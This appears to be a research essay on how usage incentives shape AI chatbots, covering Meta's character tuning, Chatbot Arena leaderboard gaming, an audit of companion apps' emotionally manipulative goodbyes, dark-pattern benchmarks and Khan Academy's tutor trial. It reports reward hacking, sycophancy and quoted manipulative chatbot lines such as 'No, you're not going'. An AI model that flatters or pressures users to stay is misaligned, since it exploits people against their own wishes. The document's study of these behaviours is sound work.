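Seven of the eight versions released after launch raised engagement. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, and version 14 raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%. The largest gain in depth was 19.4%. These tests partly fill a gap left by the simulated-feedback experiments, none of which trained a model to bring people back on another day. Meta's engineers selected versions partly by how regularly real people returned, and they succeeded. But a one-week test can't show whether people kept returning after it ended or were glad they did.

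Some of the gains probably came from things users wanted. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of test answers that violated a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Unnecessary refusals, measured on users' own prompts, fell from more than 20% to under 5% over the whole project. Letting people ask a character for images raised breadth by 1.7%. The next version, which also let characters send images without being asked, raised it another 2.1%, but that version included other improvements too.

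Changes in tone are harder to interpret. The share of answers with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, while the share that an automated judge classified as preachy fell from about 25% to under 18%. Less preachy answers may mean that users received fewer tiresome lectures, or that they received fewer warnings they needed. The main measures Meta lists for tracking answers include length, emojis, refusals and tone, but not flattery or whether people were better off.

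Tuning for social chat may also have reduced accuracy somewhat. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a test of difficult math problems, compared with 68.0% for the general-purpose Llama model of the same size. The gap was smaller on a test of general knowledge (79.5% against 83.6%). Meta's engineers accepted the lower scores because they were building companions and entertainers, but a charity that tuned a tutor the same way would have more reason to worry about them.

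### Why Meta didn't train directly on predicted reactions

The failure was version 12, which left breadth almost unchanged and reduced depth by 2.9%. Yet the reward model trained on users' conversations had scored its answers higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored the new answers higher in only 43.7%. Version 12 had learned to give answers that scored well with one reward model but didn't appeal to people. The engineers now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning and aim for about 60%.

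*CharacterFlywheel* also describes models built to predict how users would react. One estimated the chance that a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, and others predicted a thumbs up, a thumbs down, a heart or written feedback. The predictions of continuing and of a thumbs up agreed closely with the main reward model, but the paper gives several reasons why training the characters to raise them directly would be unsafe.

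Users often skipped the thumbs up when a character asked a clarifying question, and gave it when they got a final, concrete answer. The predictor therefore favored wordy answers over questions that could have led to better ones. Users also tended to react at the end of a conversation, when flattery and pleasantries such as "have a good night" were common, so the predictor learned to reward that language too. The engineers compare the result to ChatGPT's sycophancy.

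Other weaknesses came from mixing different kinds of conversation in the data. Romantic role-play and image requests, for example, had different proportions of positive and negative reactions, so a predictor could get good results by recognizing the kind of conversation without assessing the answer. Predictors also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier and too little to the latest reply.

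Meta's solution was to use the predictions only to help rank candidate answers. As in Meta's experiment with predicted hearts, a model writes several answers to each prompt, and the best one becomes an example for the next round of training. The engineers choose it by combining the predicted reactions with other scores, and discard it if its score is too low. The predictions therefore affect which answers are used for training, but Meta doesn't train the characters for thousands of steps to maximize the predicted reactions.

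The number of candidates limits how far one round of ranking can distort the examples. If a certain kind of answer appears with probability *p*, the chance that it appears at least once among *k* candidates is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose the predictor scores effusive farewells highly, but the model writes them in only 1 of every 1,000 answers. With eight candidates to choose from, such farewells can appear in at most about 0.8% of the selected examples. Direct training has no such limit because it can keep making high-scoring answers more common.

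The limit protects people less when the model already flatters them often, because most sets of candidates will then include a flattering answer. Meta rebuilds the examples for each new version, so a small bias could also grow from one version to the next. Meta's other scores may prevent this, but the paper doesn't report testing it.

The fix also serves Meta's goal of increasing engagement. The engineers rejected direct training because a model could exploit the predictions without becoming more engaging, not because they had found that engaging characters harmed people. They still selected new versions by breadth and depth, and annotators judged which answers were more engaging. A charity could use the same method to improve learning or health instead, but it would first need a way to measure them.

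### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking

A developer can also tune a model to impress the public before releasing it as a product. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site combines these votes into a public ranking that reporters, companies and researchers follow closely.

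Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain how the ranking works. Each model *i* has a strength π*ᵢ*, and

probability that model *i* beats model *j* = π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*).

The site estimates the model strengths that best fit the votes and converts them into scores. It can compare two models that were never matched directly by using their results against common opponents. The scores use the same scale as chess ratings, so a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time.

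Developers use the same formula to train reward models, except that they write the logarithm of π as *r*. A developer who tunes a model to climb the ranking is doing preference training with the site's visitors as the raters, so the model will learn to do whatever those visitors reward. That may include agreeing with users, since the site's voters favored the more agreeable answer when a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships.

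The ranking matters even to a developer that gives its model away, because a high rank brings attention and standing. Meta released Llama 4 for others to download and run, and it earns no user revenue when they do. But Meta also uses Llama models in its own apps, so the episode that followed can't show how a developer without a business would pursue the same ranking.

### The Llama 4 that people voted for

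In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the site, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it was not the model Meta had released. Meta's announcement had attributed the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version." The programmer Simon Willison missed that phrase when he reported the ranking in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, and he later added a correction.

The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of that model's contests for public inspection and added the released model to the ranking. By April 12, the released model was in 32nd place, according to The Decoder (2025).

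The Decoder cautions that the differences between scores are often marginal, so the fall of 30 places may overstate the difference between the two versions. Voters also ranked some older systems above Anthropic's widely used Claude models. Still, the gap shows that Meta could make a version that voters liked considerably more than the one it gave the public. That version wasn't necessarily less honest, since voters may have preferred it for good reasons, such as clearer explanations.

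Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested many more versions. They sampled contests on the site and identified 27 private Meta variants in March 2025, shortly before the Llama 4 release, and 16 more on a separate ranking for models that interpret images. Google had ten private variants in the first three months of that year. Developers could see each variant's score and didn't have to publish every score.

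Choosing the best of many scores exaggerates a model's strength, because every score depends partly on luck. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting the same small model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they disclose that interest.

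Arena's operators replied that the two scores for the identical model were within the margin of error. They also disputed a simulation of the benefit from testing many variants. Singh and colleagues describe its result as a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. The operators pointed out that the gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. They estimated it at about 11 points after 50 tests of 3,000 votes each, and said it disappears as new votes arrive. A lead of 11 points means winning less than 52% of contests.

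The operators are probably right that luck alone gives a developer only a small and temporary advantage. But new votes won't remove an advantage that comes from a style voters like, because the new voters like it too. The reply says that any larger gain must come from real improvement, and that helping providers find their best models is good. That defense works only if the answers people vote for are also better for them. Willison was disappointed by an earlier reply because it didn't address the incentive that private testing gives companies to game the rankings.

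### What developers gain from the votes

Developers also receive visitors' questions, which they can use for training. To test how much this could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model for the same number of steps, varying only how much of the training data came from the site. They used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers with those of a small Llama model on 500 difficult questions from the site's users, and also gave each copy a standard test of general knowledge.

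| Training data from the site | Wins against Llama | General knowledge score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The copies became much better at answering the site's questions, but their knowledge didn't improve. Arena's operators replied that a fixed set of questions with an automated judge doesn't represent live voting by people, so the gain on the actual ranking could be smaller. The experiment also didn't measure sycophancy, and the copies may just have learned to handle the puzzles and programming questions that visitors often ask.

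Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of this data, 68 times the combined share of a group of academic and nonprofit labs that includes the Allen Institute for AI and Stanford. Singh and colleagues found no academic lab testing private variants, and they suspect that only certain companies knew such tests were possible. Arena's operators say that any provider may run them and that larger labs submit more models because they develop more. Academic labs may have lacked the information or the staff to run tests, or they may have been less interested in winning votes because they have no customers. The records don't show which.

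Arena has since tightened its rules. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, has been in force since April 2026. A developer that wants a model ranked before its public release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the model from the ranking if the released model differs. Scores based on pre-release votes remain preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Developers may still test several private variants and release the one voters like best.

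The rule makes the ranking less misleading, but it could also expose users to more of whatever wins votes. People who downloaded Llama 4 didn't get the version that Meta had customized for voters. A developer that wants a high rank now has to release the version that voters rated, even if flattery helped it win votes.

Arena has become a business. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its paid evaluation service brings in $100 million a year at the current rate. The company raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion (HedgeCo.Net, *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). It now also measures factual accuracy and how well models complete tasks, which may make popularity less important to its customers.

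Arena's visitors still vote without pay. When they try an unreleased model, Arena shares their conversations with the developer after using software to remove personal and sensitive details. Visitors get free access to many models in return, and the policy is public. Whether this arrangement exploits them depends on how many would object if they read the policy.

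## Audits comparing apps that sell to their users with one that does not

Outsiders can study how a provider without user revenue behaves by talking to finished apps and comparing the replies. The closest attempt is a 2025 study of six companion apps, which offer an AI friend, partner or fictional character to talk to. Five sold premium add-ons. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, sold none, and it was the only one that never answered a goodbye with emotional pressure to stay. But it differed from the others in several ways besides funding.

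### How six apps answered a goodbye

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School led the study, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026). It explains that people often say goodbye before they close a chat, which gives an app a chance to keep them chatting. In 200 new conversations with each app, the researchers waited until the chatbot had replied to four messages, then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now." Two coders marked the replies that used emotional manipulation, and they agreed in nearly every case.

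| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the five apps with add-ons is 37.4%, which matches the figure in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). Including Flourish lowers the average to 31%. One passage in the paper's discussion gives the share as nearly half, but the counts for the individual apps don't support that.

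These rates describe how apps behave toward a new user after a few minutes of chat, and only when the user announces that they are leaving. In an earlier part of the research, nearly a quarter of users on three companion apps did so.

### What the manipulative replies achieve

The researchers sorted the replies into six tactics and tested five of those tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 participants each talked with a chatbot named Jessie for 15 minutes, then said goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or a manipulative line taken from the audit, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies in an imaginary app and rated their intention to stop using it on a scale from 0 to 100.

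| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Seconds people stayed | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (neutral farewell) | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 16 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 | 43 |
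| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as before | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The curiosity hook, "I want to say one more thing," worked best. People who got it sent an average of 3.6 more messages, compared with 0.23 after a neutral farewell. The Harvard Gazette's 14-fold increase presumably refers to messages, since time rose only about sixfold. The hook kept people in the chat for an extra 82 seconds, a trivial amount that would add up if it happened every evening.

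Curiosity explained the effect of the hook, and anger led people to write more after all five tactics, often to object. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that three-quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, and one reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough." A further experiment with 1,160 people found that the hook worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15, and that people who got the hook expected no more enjoyment from continuing than those who got a neutral farewell. Usage gained this way fits the definition of exploitation, because most people would probably reject the method if they recognized it.

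Restraint and emotional neglect made people much more likely to say they would quit the app and warn others about it. The curiosity hook had no such effect, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. A company that tracked both usage and complaints would have reason to drop the first two tactics and keep the hook. De Freitas adds that curiosity works less well on people who sense an intention to manipulate them, but this doesn't protect people who don't notice.

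The apps' actual replies don't look tuned for this purpose. The most common tactic, telling people they were leaving too soon, was one of the two weakest in the experiment, while the hook made up only 16% of manipulative replies. Perhaps the tactics work differently on people who have used a companion app for months, or the replies may be a by-product of training chatbots to sound attached to their users.

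The hook would work just as well for a charity whose grant depends on usage.

### Why Flourish's zero doesn't isolate funding

The researchers attributed Flourish's result to its purpose, which was wellness rather than retention. They didn't attribute it to the app's lack of premium add-ons. The comparison can't separate the effects of purpose and revenue, because Flourish differed from the other five apps in both, as well as in legal form and product type.

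The type of product could explain much of the gap. For PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character playing a jealous lover may refuse to let the user leave because the role calls for it. De Freitas found in earlier work that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion, according to the Harvard Gazette. Physically restraining a client would be bad practice for a wellness coach, regardless of who was paying.

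The five commercial apps also differ greatly from one another. PolyBuzz's rate is 45.5 percentage points above Chai's, while Chai's is only 13.5 points above Flourish's. All five sold add-ons, so selling to users can't by itself determine how often an app manipulates them, though it may make manipulation more likely.

Flourish used none of these tactics in 200 goodbyes, so its true rate in such short chats is probably below 1.5%. But only one of the six apps had no add-ons, which makes the comparison weak evidence about the effect of funding. If funding made no difference and the apps' rates varied for other reasons, that app would still have had a one-in-six chance of having the lowest rate.

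The testing method also varied. The researchers tested Chai and Flourish, the two apps with the lowest rates, through programming interfaces that let them start conversations automatically. The replies may have been the same as in the apps themselves, but an auditor would want to check.

Flourish's result also fits the view that training signals matter more than revenue. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that in fall 2024 the app ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, with instructions written by psychologists, and that the company never used its users' data to train the models. The app did use each person's ratings to adjust the chatbot's style for them. A chatbot trained directly on users' reactions is more likely to learn flattery, since Meta's engineers found that reactions at the end of a conversation tend to reward flattery and pleasantries.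 The farewell study does not show whether the commercial apps' replies came from training, written instructions or something else.

### How Flourish earns money now

Flourish's maker, Flourish Science, is a public benefit company, a business that commits itself to a social purpose but can still pay its shareholders. The nondistribution constraint on nonprofits therefore doesn't apply to it. At the time of the audit, Flourish was more like a startup that hadn't begun to charge than a donor-funded service.

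Flourish now sells subscriptions, which its App Store page lists at prices from $4.99 a week to $95.99 a year, though the app is free to download. Flourish Science also works with healthcare organizations, employers and universities, which are increasingly adopting the app. The audit's result of zero for Flourish predates these subscriptions, so it isn't evidence about the current product.

Even without premium add-ons, the company had reasons to want people to return. The app gave users badges and a running count of their activity, and sent daily reminders to those who opted in. Cachia and colleagues tested it on 486 students at three American colleges, who either got the app free for six weeks or went on a waiting list. They present the students' reported use of 3.49 days a week as a sign of the app's "intrinsic appeal." When the company announced an award in May 2026, it mentioned having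 more than 10,000 monthly active users.

Usage improved Flourish's standing, yet its chatbot let users leave without trying to manipulate them into staying. This suggests that rewards for usage don't always lead to every kind of manipulation. The app's reminders and badges may even have helped the students. Those with the app reported somewhat better mood and less loneliness than those on the waiting list, although the groups didn't differ significantly in depression, anxiety or stress. Some of the benefit could have come from knowing they were getting help, since the comparison group was still waiting for it.

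A test of how apps respond to goodbyes covers only one way they can exploit people. It wouldn't detect flattery earlier in the chat or show what happens to users' data. Flourish's App Store page, for example, lists identifiers that the company may use to track people across other companies' apps and websites.

De Freitas also has a financial interest in Flourish, the app that came out best. He advises Flourish Science and holds shares in it, according to a disclosure in a paper he co-wrote with Cachia and others. The disclosure doesn't give a starting date, so he may have acquired the interest after the audit. The coding is unlikely to be badly biased, because replies such as "No, you're not going" are easy to recognize and the two coders agreed on all 200 from Flourish. The choice of Flourish as the comparison is harder to assess, since another wellness app might have scored differently.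 Later accounts sometimes omit Flourish. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, for example, describes an audit of five platforms that all used manipulative tactics.

### How openly released models score beside paid ones

Larger audits compare the models underneath such apps. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models for dark patterns, which are designs that steer people against their own intentions. Each model answered 660 prompts once, and three of the 14 models judged all the answers. The prompts were written to bring out six patterns: favoring the developer's own products (brand bias), fostering a sense of friendship (user retention), sycophancy, posing as a person, producing harmful content, and changing the meaning of a text when asked only to rephrase it.

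Three of the models with published scores are openly released, so anyone can download and run them without paying the developer for each use. Developers sell access to the other 11. The table shows the average scores for each group.

| Pattern | Three open models | Eleven proprietary models |
|---|---|---|
| All six patterns | 59% | 46% |
| User retention | 85% | 75% |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 10% |
| Brand bias | 12% | 34% |

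If selling access caused these habits, the open models should have scored lower. They scored lower only on brand bias, the habit most closely tied to selling. Even on that measure, Meta's Llama 3 70B favored its maker in 26% of answers, while two models from the French company Mistral rarely favored theirs. Kran and colleagues suggest that one of the Mistral models may have been too weak to show the bias.

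The comparison is rough, because the open models also differ from the others in size and safety training, and both Meta and Mistral are companies. The differences among the sellers are at least as large. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell subscriptions, but Anthropic's models showed dark patterns in 30% to 36% of answers and OpenAI's in 48% to 61%. Kran and colleagues think a developer's values and attention to safety may explain this gap.

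The retention scores cover mild behavior, although they look alarming. In a typical prompt, someone who has had a terrible day and has nobody to talk to asks the chatbot to be a friend for a while. A warm answer can count as a dark pattern, but it is much less troubling than begging the person not to leave. The researchers also derived their categories mainly from the incentives of subscription businesses, so the categories could miss habits that suit a donor-funded provider, such as coaxing people into favorable survey answers.

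All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since released several newer generations. Kran and colleagues also tested them without the private instructions that companies add to their products. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what users of a free assistant encounter today.

HumaneBench, released in late 2025, comes closer to the decisions a provider makes. Rumage (2025) notes that its developer, Building Humane Technology, is a public benefit corporation founded in 2024. According to Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being*, the test gave 15 models 800 prompts on matters such as body image and unhealthy attachment. The researchers repeated the test with an instruction to put people's wellbeing first, and again with an instruction to disregard it.

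Most models behaved acceptably by default, but ten of the 15 turned harmful when told to ignore people's interests. According to ForkLog, the four that held up were GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, none of which is openly released. Erika Anderson, who founded Building Humane Technology, told TechCrunch that "addiction is amazing business" (Bellan, 2025, *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human wellbeing*). Yet all four models came from companies that sell subscriptions and could in principle profit from addiction.

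HumaneBench suggests that the choice of model and the wording of its instructions both matter for a charity that rents a model. A charity is unlikely to tell an assistant to ignore its users' interests. It is more likely to give a milder instruction, such as to encourage daily use, and a model that resists the harsher instruction might still follow that one.

A newer project, MIT Media Lab's *Whether AI supports mental health or encourages harm?*, tested ten leading models in 48,540 conversations with simulated adults and teenagers. The conversations are longer, so flattery and attachment have time to build up. But like DarkBench and HumaneBench, the project compares models, so it can't show whether a provider's funding affects the apps it builds with them.

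### An audit that could separate funding from product

A more informative audit would cover many more apps and could use fewer goodbyes per app. The rates of the five commercial apps have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. If free apps without user revenue vary as much, auditors would need roughly 30 apps of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 15 points. Fifty goodbyes per app would be enough, for a total of 3,000, compared with 1,200 in the original study.

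The auditors would also have to match the apps, for example by pairing a homework tutor funded by grants with one that sells subscriptions, for pupils of the same age and preferably on the same underlying model. Each pair should face the same tests, including a user who seeks praise for a bad plan and a task the software fails to complete. Some of the simulated users should seem lonely or dependent, because the models trained on simulated approval sometimes gave their worst advice only to such people. To learn why two apps differ, the auditors would need to know which metrics each team used to choose between versions.

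Matching can't remove every difference. People who care more about users may be more likely to start a charity, and their apps might be gentler however they were funded. Following apps whose funding changes would help, since the founders and product often stay the same.

Flourish is an obvious first choice for a repeat audit because it now sells subscriptions. Anyone could send it another 200 goodbyes and compare the result with the original audit, which found no manipulative replies. If some appear this time, the auditors would still have to find out whether the company had also changed the underlying model. If the rate is still zero, at least one app will have begun charging its users without manipulating those who say goodbye.

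## A two-year school trial of Khan Academy's AI tutor

Khan Academy, known for its free videos and exercises in math and other school subjects, is a nonprofit, unlike Flourish's maker. In 2023 it released Khanmigo, an AI tutor that gives hints and asks questions instead of supplying answers. Most students barely used it. Khan Academy redesigned it to be harder to ignore, but still didn't let it hand out answers. A randomized trial that ended just before the redesign recorded how students used the tutor and how much math they learned.

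### Who pays for Khanmigo

Students who use Khanmigo at school pay nothing, but it brings in money. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), the paper on the trial, reports that a license costs about $15 per student per year. Khan Academy has also sold subscriptions to families.

Donors and governments have often helped schools pay for Khanmigo. Dan Meyer's critical obituary for the product, *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors*, lists $25,000 from the Gates Foundation for licenses in Newark, a $2 million commitment from another foundation in Palm Beach County, and state funds in Indiana. Microsoft sponsored licenses for teachers in 49 countries.

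Technology companies support Khan Academy in other ways. Khan Academy had early access to OpenAI's GPT-4, and Khanmigo still relies on OpenAI's technology, according to LA School Report. Google is a newer partner. *Partnering with Khan Academy on building AI tools for classrooms* (Carter, 2026) announced teaching tools built with Google's Gemini models.

Khanmigo is free to students at school, but Khan Academy can earn money for each of them through the licenses that districts buy. A district whose students ignore the tutor has less reason to renew. The case shows how a nonprofit behaves when it sells to schools, and it might behave differently if donors paid for everything.

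Khan Academy told supporters in its 2023–24 annual report that more than 221,200 people had used Khanmigo that school year. Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, wrote in the same report that the organization measures its success by its impact on learning, which a count of users doesn't measure.

### How the trial worked

Philip Oreopoulos, an economist at the University of Toronto, and Nina Low of the consultancy Charles River Associates ran the trial in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, from 2024 to 2026. The students were behind in math and already had daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes in groups of about four to eight. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades continued their usual remedial work, which in 14 of the schools included other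 practice software.

Khan Academy matched the exercises to each student's scores on MAP, a math test that students retook every term. Students could open Khanmigo, the AI tutor, in a chat window with one click. Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder and chief executive, writes in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that the organization provided data and guidance on its platform but had no part in designing or running the study.

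Students in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 standard deviations more over a school year than students in the other grades. In the second year, when they practiced more, the difference was 0.08. The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and a gain of this size would move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 52nd or 53rd.

The second-year result is statistically significant, but the two-year average narrowly misses the usual threshold, and the first year's gain of 0.02 could easily be due to chance. Results from Tennessee's own math test weren't ready when the paper appeared in August 2026. They will be a useful check, because exercises chosen using students' MAP scores may prepare them unusually well for that test.

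Khan prefers a larger figure from the paper, 0.14, which he describes as the gain among students who stayed in the remedial sessions for the whole second year. The researchers actually calculated it by dividing the average gain for everyone, 0.084, by 0.61. They did this because many students improved enough to leave the sessions, so students in the chosen grades spent only about 61% of that year in them. The calculation assumes that students stopped benefiting once they left, so it overstates the effect if they kept some of the benefit.

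When Oreopoulos and Low restricted the comparison to students still in the sessions, the average gain per term barely changed. They think this comparison understates the program's effect, because the students the program had helped most had probably left.

### Why the trial can't isolate the tutor

The chosen grades got Khan Academy's exercises and Khanmigo together, and no group got the exercises alone. The trial therefore measured

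gain = (Khan Academy practice − usual remedial work) + Khanmigo.

A total of 0.06 could mean that the exercises added 0.06 and the tutor nothing, or that each added 0.03. The exercises could also have added 0.08 while the tutor distracted students and lowered the total by 0.02. *AI-Powered Tutoring* (Oreopoulos, 2026), the trial's public registration, explains that everyone in the program would get Khanmigo because this would give the study the best chance of detecting an effect of the full program.

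Oreopoulos and Low compared the trial with an earlier study of Khan Academy without the tutor, by Eames and colleagues. An hour of practice raised scores by about 0.007 standard deviations in the trial. In the earlier study, it raised them by 0.0047 on average and by 0.0086 in the classrooms that used their time best. Practice alone could therefore explain the whole gain, but the range is wide enough that Khanmigo could also have made a small contribution.

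Within the program, students who mastered more skills each week gained more on the test. Those who chatted more with Khanmigo also did slightly better, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for skills mastered. This is weaker evidence against the tutor than it appears, because if Khanmigo helps students master more skills, accounting for those skills hides that benefit.

In *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, an article for the education news site The Hechinger Report, Barshay (2026) concludes that the tutor "didn't add anything." The trial supports a more cautious conclusion, that Khanmigo probably didn't cause much of the gain, because students used it so little.

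### How students used a tutor that withheld answers

The researchers could match messages to exercises for 563 students in the second year. Of these students, 96% messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median student did so on only a third of the days they practiced and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

Only 14.5% of the students' messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. About 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, which may be how students respond to a tutor that keeps asking them things. Another 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, and 13% were minimal replies such as "idk" or requests for the answer. Nine percent were off-task, including a request for an essay about the history of pizza.

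Some students clearly wanted answers. One told Khanmigo, in the researchers' paraphrase, to "just give me it" because the question was already marked wrong. A provider that cared only about usage could have given students the answers, but this might have hurt their learning. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on a later exam taken without it. A version limited to tutoring avoided this harm.

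Khan Academy's refusal to let Khanmigo give students answers is good evidence that it wasn't simply maximizing usage, but it is less clear that its nonprofit status was the reason. Districts pay for Khanmigo, and few would buy a tool that did students' work for them. Khan lists strict guardrails among schools' requirements in *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*. Students may have been better protected because the customer was a school that wanted them to learn.

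Khanmigo's refusal to give answers may also have reduced use less than it seems. Barshay writes that students largely stopped using Khanmigo when it wouldn't give them answers, but the trial couldn't test this because it had no version that gave answers. Oreopoulos and Low put more weight on how seldom struggling students ask for help unprompted. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology was ready for a keen student, but that most students don't use it that way. DiCerbo's explanation, in a report carried by WSB-TV, is that students "aren't great at asking questions well."

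### How Khan Academy made the tutor harder to ignore

Khanmigo began as a small icon in the corner of the exercise page. Meyer says it later expanded a second after the page loaded to ask whether the student needed help. On January 29, 2026, during the trial's second year, Khan Academy made the chat window open by default. Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often students messaged the tutor, including after mistakes, or in how many messages they sent when they did.

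A broader redesign reached districts after the trial. If a student asks for help before trying a problem, Khanmigo now offers little more than a hint and some encouragement. After a wrong answer, it appears automatically and offers to work through the problem. According to Khan Academy's *Built in the Open*, Khanmigo's help can then be more direct and may include going through the student's work and explaining what went wrong.

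Students can still decline the help, and schools can turn the tutor off. Khan expects all of Khan Academy's district partners to use the new version this school year. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports that some changes are working well and others still need improvement.

Khan also told Barshay that he plans to give students credit for using Khanmigo after a mistake. A question redone with its help would count toward the five correct answers.

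### Whether the redesign serves learning or raises the count

One interpretation is that Khan Academy removed a real obstacle to learning. In the old version, students had to recognize that they needed help and work out how to ask for it, which is hardest for those who are most confused. The new version offers help after a mistake, so these students get it without having to ask.

A companion experiment gives this some support. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) studied more than 6,000 middle school students in the same county who used a different practice program. They randomly gave some students AI help while others used the program without it, a comparison missing from the Khanmigo trial. After a mistake, students with AI help needed fewer attempts to get back to a correct answer, although they got through fewer questions overall. The benefits on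 a later test were much less certain. When the AI was part of a program that required mastery, the gains were only marginally significant and mostly on material the students had practiced.

Khan Academy's product tests also suggest that it cares about more than usage. It reports running about 20 A/B tests between October 2025 and April 2026, covering more than 15 million tutoring conversations. The three main metrics were how quickly Khanmigo replied, whether the student solved the next problem without help, and whether the student was reasoning or just receiving information. None is the kind of retention measure that the evaluation playbook recommends. The team also checked that new versions didn't make more math errors or give away more answers.

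In one test, when Khanmigo received a summary of each student's recent right and wrong answers, success on the next problem rose by 3.4%. Meta's engineers, by contrast, chose between versions of their characters based on how much people used each one.

These tests compare one version of Khanmigo with another, so they can't show whether students learn more with Khanmigo than without it. Solving the next problem on the same skill is also a lenient test of learning, since the student has just had help with a similar one.

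The less favorable interpretation is that the redesign will raise usage whether or not students learn more. In the trial, students made mistakes in 56,362 exercise sessions and messaged Khanmigo in 9,362 of them. If the tutor had opened after every mistake and Khan Academy had counted each of those sessions as a use, the count would have been about six times as high, even if students had sent no more messages.

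Credit could distort the figures further, because students would have a reason to click through the tutor's help just for the credit. If assisted answers also count toward mastering a skill, the number of skills mastered could rise without any extra learning. That would make a useful measure less reliable, since mastery was more closely associated with test scores in the trial than chats or practice time were.

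Other trials confirm that greater use doesn't always improve learning. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports a trial of an AI reading program in elementary schools, where many children ignored the program even during sessions set aside for it. Human tutors who encouraged the children raised engagement by 71% to 80%, but achievement didn't improve.

More AI can also do harm. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a University of Maryland experiment in which 15 of 30 professors, chosen at random, added an AI assistant to their classes. The assistant reduced students' engagement and hurt their grades.

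On balance, the evidence favors the first interpretation. Khan Academy kept withholding answers from students, tested changes against a measure of learning, and publicly admitted that students weren't using its tutor much. The plan to give students credit for accepting help is harder to defend, because it rewards use directly and its value depends on whether they learn from that help.

A new trial could settle whether the redesigned tutor helps students learn or only gets them to use it more. Because schools can turn Khanmigo off, a district could randomly choose which classes get the redesigned tutor and which get the same exercises without it, then test all the students weeks later without help. If students with the tutor used it often but scored no better than the others, the redesign would be increasing use without improving learning.

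Such a trial would have to be large. A trial as precise as the Tennessee study could reliably detect only yearly effects of about 0.10 standard deviations or more, and the whole program achieved less than that. Detecting an effect of 0.05 would take roughly four times as many schools, or about 70.

Khan Academy could learn something sooner by randomly withholding the automatic help from some students. It would have to compare all the students offered the help, including those who dismissed it, with those who weren't, because students who accept help may be more motivated. It could also report separately how many conversations students start themselves. Its decisions about changes that raised use but left learning unchanged would be the most revealing, since keeping them would suggest that usage had become a goal in itself.

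### How UPchieve handled an unpopular AI tutor

UPchieve, a nonprofit that connects students in lower-income communities with human tutors online, had a similar problem but gave up on its AI tutor. When it offered students a choice, only 20% picked the AI, and those who did rarely used it again, Nonprofit Quarterly reported in May 2026. UPchieve now uses AI to support its human tutors, for example by summarizing their sessions for students and teachers.

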